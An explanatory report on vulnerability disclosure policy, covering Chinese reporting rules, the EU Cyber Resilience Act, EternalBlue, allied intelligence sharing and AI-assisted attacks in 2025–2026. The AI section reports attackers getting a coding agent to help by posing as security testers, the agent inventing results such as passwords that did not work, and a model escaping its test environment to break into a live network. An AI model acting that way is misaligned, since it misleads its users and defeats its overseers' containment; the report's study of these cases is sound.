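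This was close to textbook coordinated disclosure, because Alibaba went first to Apache, which could fix the flaw, and kept it informed. In December, however, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The company said it was suspended because it had not told the ministry promptly.

If Alibaba's two-day reporting deadline began when it wrote to Apache, the ministry should have had its report by 26 November, about two weeks before talk of the flaw spread. Chinese officials would have known before operators anywhere else, and could have used the time to protect Chinese networks or to attack foreign ones. Outsiders would not have been able to tell which they were doing.

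The ministry may have based the penalty on the new rules or on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract, and an anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the contract was more likely. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that the ministry had penalised a firm that told the maintainer but not the state. Alibaba Cloud promised to improve its compliance.

Scott and colleagues then looked for signs that the rules had deterred Chinese researchers from reporting flaws. They collected about 24,000 public credits for reported flaws from Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and the Linux company Red Hat, and checked for a drop around three dates: the first draft of the reporting duty in July 2020, the final text in July 2021 and its start that September. They concluded that such laws can affect the number of reports, but that the effect was smaller and less consistent than expected. The data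 were noisy because companies credit researchers in different ways and publish long after they receive a report. The study therefore doesn't rule out a chilling effect, but it is evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers stopped reporting to foreign companies altogether.

### Who reads the reports in China

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the mandatory reports can go. The rules require the industry ministry to share them with the police ministry and with China's national incident team, CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and shares data from it with partner organisations so that they can protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, which Cary and Del Rosso describe as a contractor for the Chinese military with a link to the hacking of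 the US insurer Anthem. A Chinese company can therefore report a flaw to a civilian ministry for defensive reasons, and an intelligence office can receive it through CNCERT/CC.

This shows that reports have a route to spies, but not that spies have used any particular report. Only Chinese nationals can access the ministry's platform, and Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm who sees which reports inside it. They also do not trace any flaw from a mandatory report to an attack. The rest of their evidence is circumstantial. The national team's database for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. A foreign company that was filing reports with the ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that the ministry sent it none about its own products and that it was receiving far fewer reports from China.

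Microsoft's annual security report for 2022 linked a rise in Chinese hacking groups' use of zero-days to the new rules. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* quotes the report as calling the rules "a major step" towards making zero-day attacks a state priority. But Microsoft called the connection only likely, and it had less than a year of data.

The evidence is firmer for other channels. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws in its own separate database while it judged their value for spying. The database's managers later changed publication dates to hide the delays, according to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*. Companies must still supply flaws to the database to be its partners. From the membership terms,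 Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the 151 partner companies must together provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest.

These channels make it more plausible that the state would use the mandatory reports for attacks. They also weaken the claim that the state depends on those reports, because the intelligence ministry has its own suppliers. China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal that the reporting rules aim to prevent leaks. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system could also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can write rules to detect attacks before a fix exists. That would be much the same service MAPP provides.

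### Europe's duty to report attacks

Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about an unfixed flaw, but only when they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. They do not have to report a flaw that a researcher or an AI model has found if no one is known to have exploited it. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents that affect a product.

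For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer files three reports. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, set out what each must contain.

| Report | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | The manufacturer, the product and a title; if known, the EU countries where the product is on sale |
| Notification | 72 hours after learning of it | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, the steps taken and the steps users can take |
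| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A full description, the severity and impact, and details of the fix; if known, the attacker |

The manufacturer files through a single website that ENISA runs. The report goes first to ENISA and, at the same time, to the national incident team of the country where the company has its main EU establishment, normally where it makes most decisions about its products' security. A US company that makes those decisions in Dublin would report to the Irish team. If a company has no EU establishment, the location of its authorised representative generally determines which team receives the report. The national team then forwards the report without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, which for a popular product can mean all 27 member states. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but it can limit the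 warning based on risk instead of telling the public, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

This flow has two exceptions. The national team that first receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries or withhold it from them if spreading it would create a greater security risk. A European Commission regulation adopted in December 2025 sets the conditions for doing so. In rarer cases, the manufacturer can mark its 72-hour report as meeting one of three special conditions, and ENISA then gets only partial information until the national team releases the rest.

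The reporting duty began on schedule on 11 September 2026, and ENISA opened the website the same day. In late June, manufacturers still had no platform to use, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a basic first version that worked only in English. Companies had to type each report into a form because their own systems couldn't connect to the platform. A company that picked the wrong national team might have to file again, which is a serious nuisance with a 24-hour deadline. The website was to accept voluntary reports of other flaws later, and the nonprofits that support open-source projects do not have to report until December 2027.

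ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The agency's first compulsory trends report is not due until September 2028. The early record therefore contains more information about forms and deadlines than about whether a warning that reached, say, the Portuguese team stopped an attack in Portugal.

### A store of flaws as a target

Any government that collects reports of unpatched flaws risks having them stolen, which is one objection Cary and Del Rosso raise to a US copy of the Chinese system. A spy who broke into a shared database would learn about usable flaws and which of the spy's own operations defenders had noticed. Cary and Del Rosso doubt the defensive gain would justify the risk, because the US government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks. In addition, makers typically fixed a reported flaw within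 nine days in 2018 and 2019, which left officials little time to act.

The EU's law partly addresses this concern. It covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so the store should be much smaller than one that covers every discovered flaw, and a thief gains less from flaws already in use. A full technical description is required only once a remedy exists. National teams can hold back a dangerous report, and ENISA must manage risks to the platform and tell the national teams and the Commission about any security incident there. ENISA also promised to test the platform before launch and check it periodically afterwards.

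The safeguards are weaker against the theft of knowledge about operations. The early warning names the product within a day, and an attacker who sees it may be able to infer that a secret method has been discovered. The 72-hour report describes the flaw in general terms, which is more useful to an attacker who has an AI model to search the code. Withholding reports from some countries reduces the danger, but those countries then can't warn their own operators. On balance, the narrow trigger makes the European store easier to justify than the Chinese one, because attackers already know about a flaw that is being exploited. If voluntary reports add many flaws that nobody has yet exploited, that argument won't apply to them.

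### Trusting a firm and trusting its law

After the 2012 leak, Microsoft expelled DPTech for breaking a promise and kept its other Chinese partners. The 2025 restriction instead put partners in a lower tier because of the law that applied to them, even if they had kept every promise for years, and Microsoft made no finding about any individual company.

A company's good conduct may not be enough. Alibaba handled Log4Shell as a maintainer would want a trusted recipient to, and the Chinese government penalised it. A non-disclosure agreement works only while the company is free to honour it, and a company forced to choose between Microsoft's contract and its own government will usually obey the government. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, made the same point to Bloomberg about MAPP's Chinese members and called the restriction a "fantastic change".

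Judging partners by their country's reporting law has its own weaknesses. The 2012 leak and the suspected Exchange leak both came before China's rules took effect, so a test based on those rules would have stopped neither. Governments can also put pressure on companies without a reporting law, and companies can volunteer information. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) names Qi An Xin as a MAPP partner. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the company runs both a centre for military-civil cooperation in cybersecurity and a vulnerability database that feeds China's national one. A careful check of the company would have raised questions regardless of the law. The restriction may also leave Microsoft's customers in China with weaker protection on the day of the fix, if their security supplier has had only six hours and a general description to work with. Mei Danowski, a researcher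 on China's security industry, told The Wire China that Microsoft could reasonably choose long-established firms such as Venustech and NSFOCUS if they were not under sanctions.

Both tests are therefore necessary, and the legal test has to be based on what the law requires. Microsoft's published wording refers to "countries with mandatory disclosure requirements" without naming any, and read literally it could now include the whole EU. But a European security company such as Bitdefender, a MAPP partner based in Romania, has to report exploited flaws in its own products, and Article 14 does not require it to pass on an unexploited Windows flaw that Microsoft has told it about. The Chinese rules apply whether or not a flaw has been exploited, and it is unclear how far they cover other companies' products. A fair test would consider what triggers the duty to report, whose products it covers,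 how much detail companies must give before a fix exists and which agencies receive it.

Unlike its partners, Microsoft makes Windows, so it has to report exploited Windows flaws to a European national team. In its client alert *Get Ready* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects such reports to increase the pressure on companies to tell other governments and customers as well. A company that has told a European team about an attack will find it hard to justify telling the American, British or Japanese government later.

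## EternalBlue and what intelligence allies tell each other

Intelligence agencies also hold unpatched flaws that they found or bought themselves. For each one, they must choose whether to tell the product's maker, tell only their allies, or use the flaw in secret. The NSA used one Windows exploit, EternalBlue, for years before someone stole and published it. In May 2017, other attackers used it in a worm that disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of the NSA's closest partners.

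### From spying tool to worm

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An old version of that software miscalculated the length of a list, so an attacker could send a message that wrote past the end of the memory reserved for the list. The attacker's code then ran inside the Windows kernel with full control of the machine. The victim didn't have to click on anything, so the flaw was well suited to a worm, a program that spreads by itself.

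The Washington Post, citing unnamed former officials, reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. It lost control of the exploit in stages:

- **August 2016:** A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools.
- **January 2017:** The group offered a set of Windows tools for sale.
- **14 March 2017:** Microsoft released a fix for the flaw.
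- **14 April 2017:** The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- **12 May 2017:** The WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world.

According to the Post, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft therefore got the warning only because of the theft. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

Apart from the theft, the NSA may also have leaked tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, had been using variants of NSA tools since March 2016, and that an early target was in Belgium, a NATO member. Buckeye's exploit used a related flaw in the same Windows software. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, that attack gave a rival a tool it then used against a target in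 an allied country.

### A fix that hospitals had not installed

WannaCry encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (October 2017, later revised) that the worm infected 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 suffered disruption, some because they switched systems off as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care.

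The worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a free fix was available. The auditors said that even without the fix, trusts could have kept the worm out by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them improve.

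Earlier disclosure would still have helped. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, hospitals would have had years to install the fix and would have replaced many of the vulnerable computers anyway. But a hospital that ignores two urgent alerts may ignore a third, so warning a national agency early protects hospitals only if someone makes sure they act on the warning.

### Who decides whether to disclose

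Six months after WannaCry, the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they then have five business days to claim a stake. If the agencies cannot agree, a board votes. When the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days.

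GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, described its own process in November 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British defenders, is part of GCHQ.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce, State, Defense and the CIA | A panel of intelligence experts, then a GCHQ board for harder cases; a committee under the NCSC's head oversees both |
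| Reasons to disclose | Wide use of the product, likely harm, the chance that others will find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix | The risk to British government, infrastructure, companies and citizens, and whether a fix is possible |
| Reasons to keep | Value for intelligence, policing or military operations | Intelligence value, and the lack of another way to get the same information |
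| Other criteria | Relations with industry and with other countries | |
| Flaws from allies | An agreement with a foreign partner can limit disclosure | The process can skip a flaw that a partner has already considered and then shared |
| Review of kept flaws | Every year | At least every year |

Both governments say they normally disclose flaws, but outsiders can check little of this. The first public US figures show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years. The government didn't publish how many it kept secret.

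The two sets of rules leave a gap between allies. Suppose the NSA finds a Windows flaw, the US board votes to keep it secret, and the NSA shares it with GCHQ. Britain need not review the decision, and GCHQ could not tell Microsoft without breaking its promise to the NSA. The American board may have considered relations with Britain, but its criteria do not require it to give damage to a British hospital the same weight as damage to an American one. Letting recipients disclose shared flaws would close this gap, but the NSA would then probably share fewer of them.

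The US charter also allows steps short of disclosure. The government can advise selected organisations on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, or tell allied governments about the flaw at a classified level. A classified warning can help an ally's defence ministry secure its networks, but the ministry usually can't pass the warning to a hospital.

### How allies pass secrets on

Under originator control, a recipient of intelligence may not pass it on without permission from the agency that supplied it. The 1946 agreement behind the Five Eyes alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made sharing the default for codebreaking work but restricted disclosure to third parties. A British analyst who learns from an American report that German hospitals are at risk must therefore ask the Americans before warning Germany.

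Agencies apply the rule by marking each document. A US report marked NOFORN may not go to any foreign national. One marked "REL TO USA, FVEY" may go to all Five Eyes governments, and adding Germany or Japan takes a separate decision. To reach more readers, agencies often write a second version that leaves out anything that could reveal the source.

For unclassified warnings, incident teams and companies use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The sender chooses a label, and a recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than the label allows must ask the sender.

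| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, so they rely on the sender's power to stop sharing with anyone who ignores them.

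NATO's malware-sharing platform, MISP, has similar limits built into its software. It began as a Belgian military project in 2011, and NATO soon joined its development. A member that finds malicious software enters the software's traces, such as file fingerprints and the internet addresses it contacts, and chooses how widely to share the entry. An entry marked "connected communities" changes to "this community only" when it reaches another server, so it can't spread indefinitely. Many NATO countries can use these traces to detect an attack without learning how the underlying exploit works.

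The Five Eyes agencies also issue public joint advisories. In August 2025, agencies from eight more countries, including Germany, Japan and Poland, joined them in one about Chinese state hackers who had been targeting telecoms networks since at least 2021.

In practice, the agency that finds a flaw knows first, followed by its Five Eyes partners, other allies and finally the public. This order reflects who has kept secrets in the past and has little to do with who can fix the flaw or who runs the most vulnerable machines. Microsoft, the only organisation that could repair Windows, didn't learn of the flaw behind EternalBlue until the NSA chose to tell it.

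### Why states stockpile

*Would a "Cyber Warrior" Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two rival states that depend on the same software. Each state can stockpile the flaws it finds for attack or have them fixed. The payoffs weigh the advantage from attacking against the harm to a state's own society from leaving flaws open. The main result is that at least one state will prefer to be aggressive, so an arrangement in which both only defend is not stable.

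A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state has found a flaw. Attacking with it is worth *g*, an attack by the rival through the same flaw would cost *h*, and the rival finds the flaw too with probability *q*. Disclosure is worth zero. The value of stockpiling depends on the rival's policy:

- If the rival discloses whatever it finds, stockpiling is worth (1 − *q*)*g*, because the flaw remains usable only if the rival misses it.
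- If the rival also stockpiles, it is worth *g* − *qh*.

With *g* = 10, *h* = 100 and *q* = 0.2, stockpiling is worth 8 against a rival that discloses and −10 against one that stockpiles, so one state stockpiles and the other discloses. If *q* falls below 0.1, both stockpile.

Estimates of *q* vary. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of exploits in 2017 and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws each year. Also in 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% for other software. Even at the lower rate, if it stayed constant, outsiders would discover about 25% of the flaws over five years, roughly as long as the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue. Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws. Such models should raise the rate and weaken the case for stockpiling.

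EternalBlue exposes several weak assumptions in a game like this. WannaCry's makers didn't need to find the flaw, because thieves had published the exploit. Disclosure didn't end the danger either, since many hospitals had not installed the fix. A two-player game also leaves out allies. If allies would lose another 300 in the same attack, a state that counted their losses would stockpile against a stockpiling rival only when *q* was below 10/400, or 2.5%. A state that counts only its own losses will therefore keep some flaws secret that the alliance as a whole would want fixed.

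### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In late 2026 AI companies told the US government about a serious weakness in cryptography. On 2 December, three US bodies announced in a joint statement on the NSA website that the companies' discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported the same day that the NSA had separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer form of encryption that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

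Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. Unnamed sources told The New York Times that Anthropic made its finding in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). If OpenAI didn't know of the earlier result, two laboratories found the same weakness within about two months, far faster than the older estimates of rediscovery suggest.

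Large American companies and Britain heard next. Eight companies endorsed the US call after private briefings, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). The eight, which include Apple, Google and Microsoft, can change the encryption in products that billions of people use, so like other software maintainers, they had a claim to early notice.

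The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes him as calling the discovery "new" and "valid". He expected only states to be able to exploit it. He would not identify the affected algorithms, and said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA".

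No comparable briefing for European Union officials is publicly known. They had to weigh the risks and reassure the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report relayed by Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to receive the most important information late. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) describes a wider fear of depending on US intelligence agencies to judge whether Europe's systems are secure.

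The affected algorithms, the method and the exact dates remain secret, as do when Britain was told and whether the other Five Eyes members were told too. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the outside evidence, most of which points to elliptic curve cryptography, which is commonly used to protect web traffic and sign software. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred an attack on 256-bit curves from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Experts began to work out the weakness from the advice on how to fix it, as they had from the Linux changes made before Meltdown was disclosed.

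Soghoian also suggests the NSA may already have known of the weaknesses and been exploiting them, though there is no public evidence that it did. He thinks the US equities process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If that is right, the board of ten agencies may have had no formal say, leaving the NSA and the companies to settle the order of access between themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that likens the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

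Secrecy harms the excluded countries less here than it would for an ordinary flaw, because the remedy is already public. European researchers also helped design the post-quantum standards in an open competition, so Europe need not rely on the NSA's assurance of their quality. Without the details, however, a German bank can't tell which systems to change first. The timetables of the best-informed organisations don't give it a clear guide either. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still gives Britain's highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

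## How quickly attackers gained AI hacking ability in 2025 and 2026

If attackers adopt AI faster than a company can approve defenders for a restricted model, defenders lose much of their head start. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 show how quickly attackers can adopt AI, although they mostly used models that anyone could get. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that open-weight models take about four to seven months to match the best closed models, which run only on their makers' servers.

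### Attacks with models anyone could use

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude ran for one to four hours and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. The group got Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

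Anthropic could watch the campaign because the model ran under its control, and it inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed and volume of the requests. It did not name the victims, so outsiders can't compare its account with the victims' accounts. Claude overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such record with the model's maker, so the known cases probably understate that kind of use.

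A year later, attackers had Artex, a free tool for similar work. It is a harness, software that lets an AI model operate hacking tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Its Chinese developer meant it for organisations testing their own networks, and it won a Chinese contest for attack and defence agents in September 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*.

From late September to early October, an attacker used Artex to find and exploit weak points at South Korean financial firms. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). At one bank the attacker got in through a service that brokers used to check on loan applications. The authorities had found no sign of stolen passwords or one-time codes (최, 2026, *AI가 은행을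 뚫었다?*), but a fraudster can convincingly impersonate a bank with only names and loan details.

The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address, where the attacker had carelessly left Artex settings and records of AI sessions in folders open to anyone. The attacker ran Artex mainly on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and used GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and the American Grok 4.6 for other sessions. The attacker also asked Claude for help finding places to sell the data. These files are good evidence of which tools the attacker used, but they don't show how much the same person could have done without AI.

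On 8 October the developer stopped updating Artex and closed its source code, citing the misuse (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*). This did not affect copies already in circulation. The same month a group based in Cambodia began using Artex against banks and other firms in Southeast Asia and beyond, and other attackers used it against dozens of Japanese companies (Jones, 2026, *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector*). Other developers published versions in more languages. The FBI found that some Artex attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access (ABC News, 2026, *What is ARTEX*).

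By 24 November, Britain's NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to the availability of harnesses, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The same month, India's national incident team warned that AI-assisted attacks had triggered unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, 2026, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*).

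Artex therefore went from winning a contest to being used in attacks in several countries within about two months. Few approval schemes could move that fast, but defenders did not need an AI company's approval in this case, because a South Korean bank could have run Artex on its own loan service as soon as the attacker could. The obstacle was more likely inside the defenders' own organisations. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent breaks something can move on to the next target, but a bank would face a crisis if its agent broke the payment system.

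### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI measures what the best models can do by having them attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Real attacks are a poor measure because attackers may not have the best models or need them. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

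AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished in 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put GPT-5.5's count at 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

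Ten runs are too few to rank the models, since a model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is more useful to know that two companies reached this level in the same month, because Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could delay attackers only until they could get similar abilities from OpenAI.

In The Last Ones, no defenders monitored the network, no security software blocked the model, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI acknowledged these limitations and concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered.

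AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, made with the security company SpecterOps, simulates a research business with separate networks for its offices, management and research. Its machines run security software, and it has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took control of the research network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of that network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

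Automated protection alone is therefore no longer enough to stop the best models, but Zero Energy had no people or AI agents responding to alarms. A team on duty around the clock would have a fair chance of noticing something during a 15-hour attack. The test was also easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. It had also turned off the models' own safeguards, which an outside attacker would have to get around.

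Models have also broken into real systems. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached live systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes a more serious case in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network using flaws it had found itself. These incidents weaken the claim that AI attacks work only in simulations, but they don't show how often such attacks succeed against alert defenders.

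### How far open-weight models are behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding the earlier closed model whose results an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, though this is weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run, at about $46 for a full run on The Last Ones compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

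A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring each task by the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, the best model can handle tasks 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long as a model *m* months behind it can:

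- Four months behind: 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8 times as long.
- Seven months behind: 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8 times as long.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so their lead over open models was probably larger at first. AISI and its American counterpart found such a gap in July when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

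Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot released the weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger security, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The gap was therefore about five months, counting to the release of the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, but the model evidently still reached about Mythos 5's level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy.

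### The forecasts of spring 2026

The Kimi result makes it possible to check what people expected when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's forecast was that others would have similar abilities in 6 to 12 months. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a May memo for IAPS, put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. In June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. If these gaps applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight or Chinese equivalent would arrive on these dates:

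| Source | Estimated gap | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Rosen and Covino, May | 7 to 8 months | November to December 2026 |
| Strait, June | 5 to 7 months | September to November 2026 |
| AISI, July | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about seven months after the announcement, which fits all four forecasts. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger public benchmark for June, rather than with April's Mythos Preview, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview had probably arrived by November. Another open model may have matched Mythos Preview earlier. The result therefore doesn't show which forecast was best, but it is evidence against the view that the head start would last for years.

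The Five Eyes agencies warned in June that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months". This warning is too vague to score in the same way. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The NCSC's "marked rise" three weeks later is compatible with this, because it concerned AI-assisted attacks, which used familiar weaknesses.

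### How soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

If AI were already supplying attackers with new exploits, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use should shrink. Mandiant found that the mean time of first exploitation in 2025 was seven days before the fix, but a few extreme cases can produce such a figure. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is (9 × 10 − 160) / 10, or minus seven days, even though defenders had ten days to apply the fix in nine of the ten cases.

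The figure covers only exploited flaws. It also relies on the first known exploitation, so any earlier secret use would make the true mean even lower. Most importantly, the data are from 2025, before Mythos Preview, so they can't measure the effect of later models.

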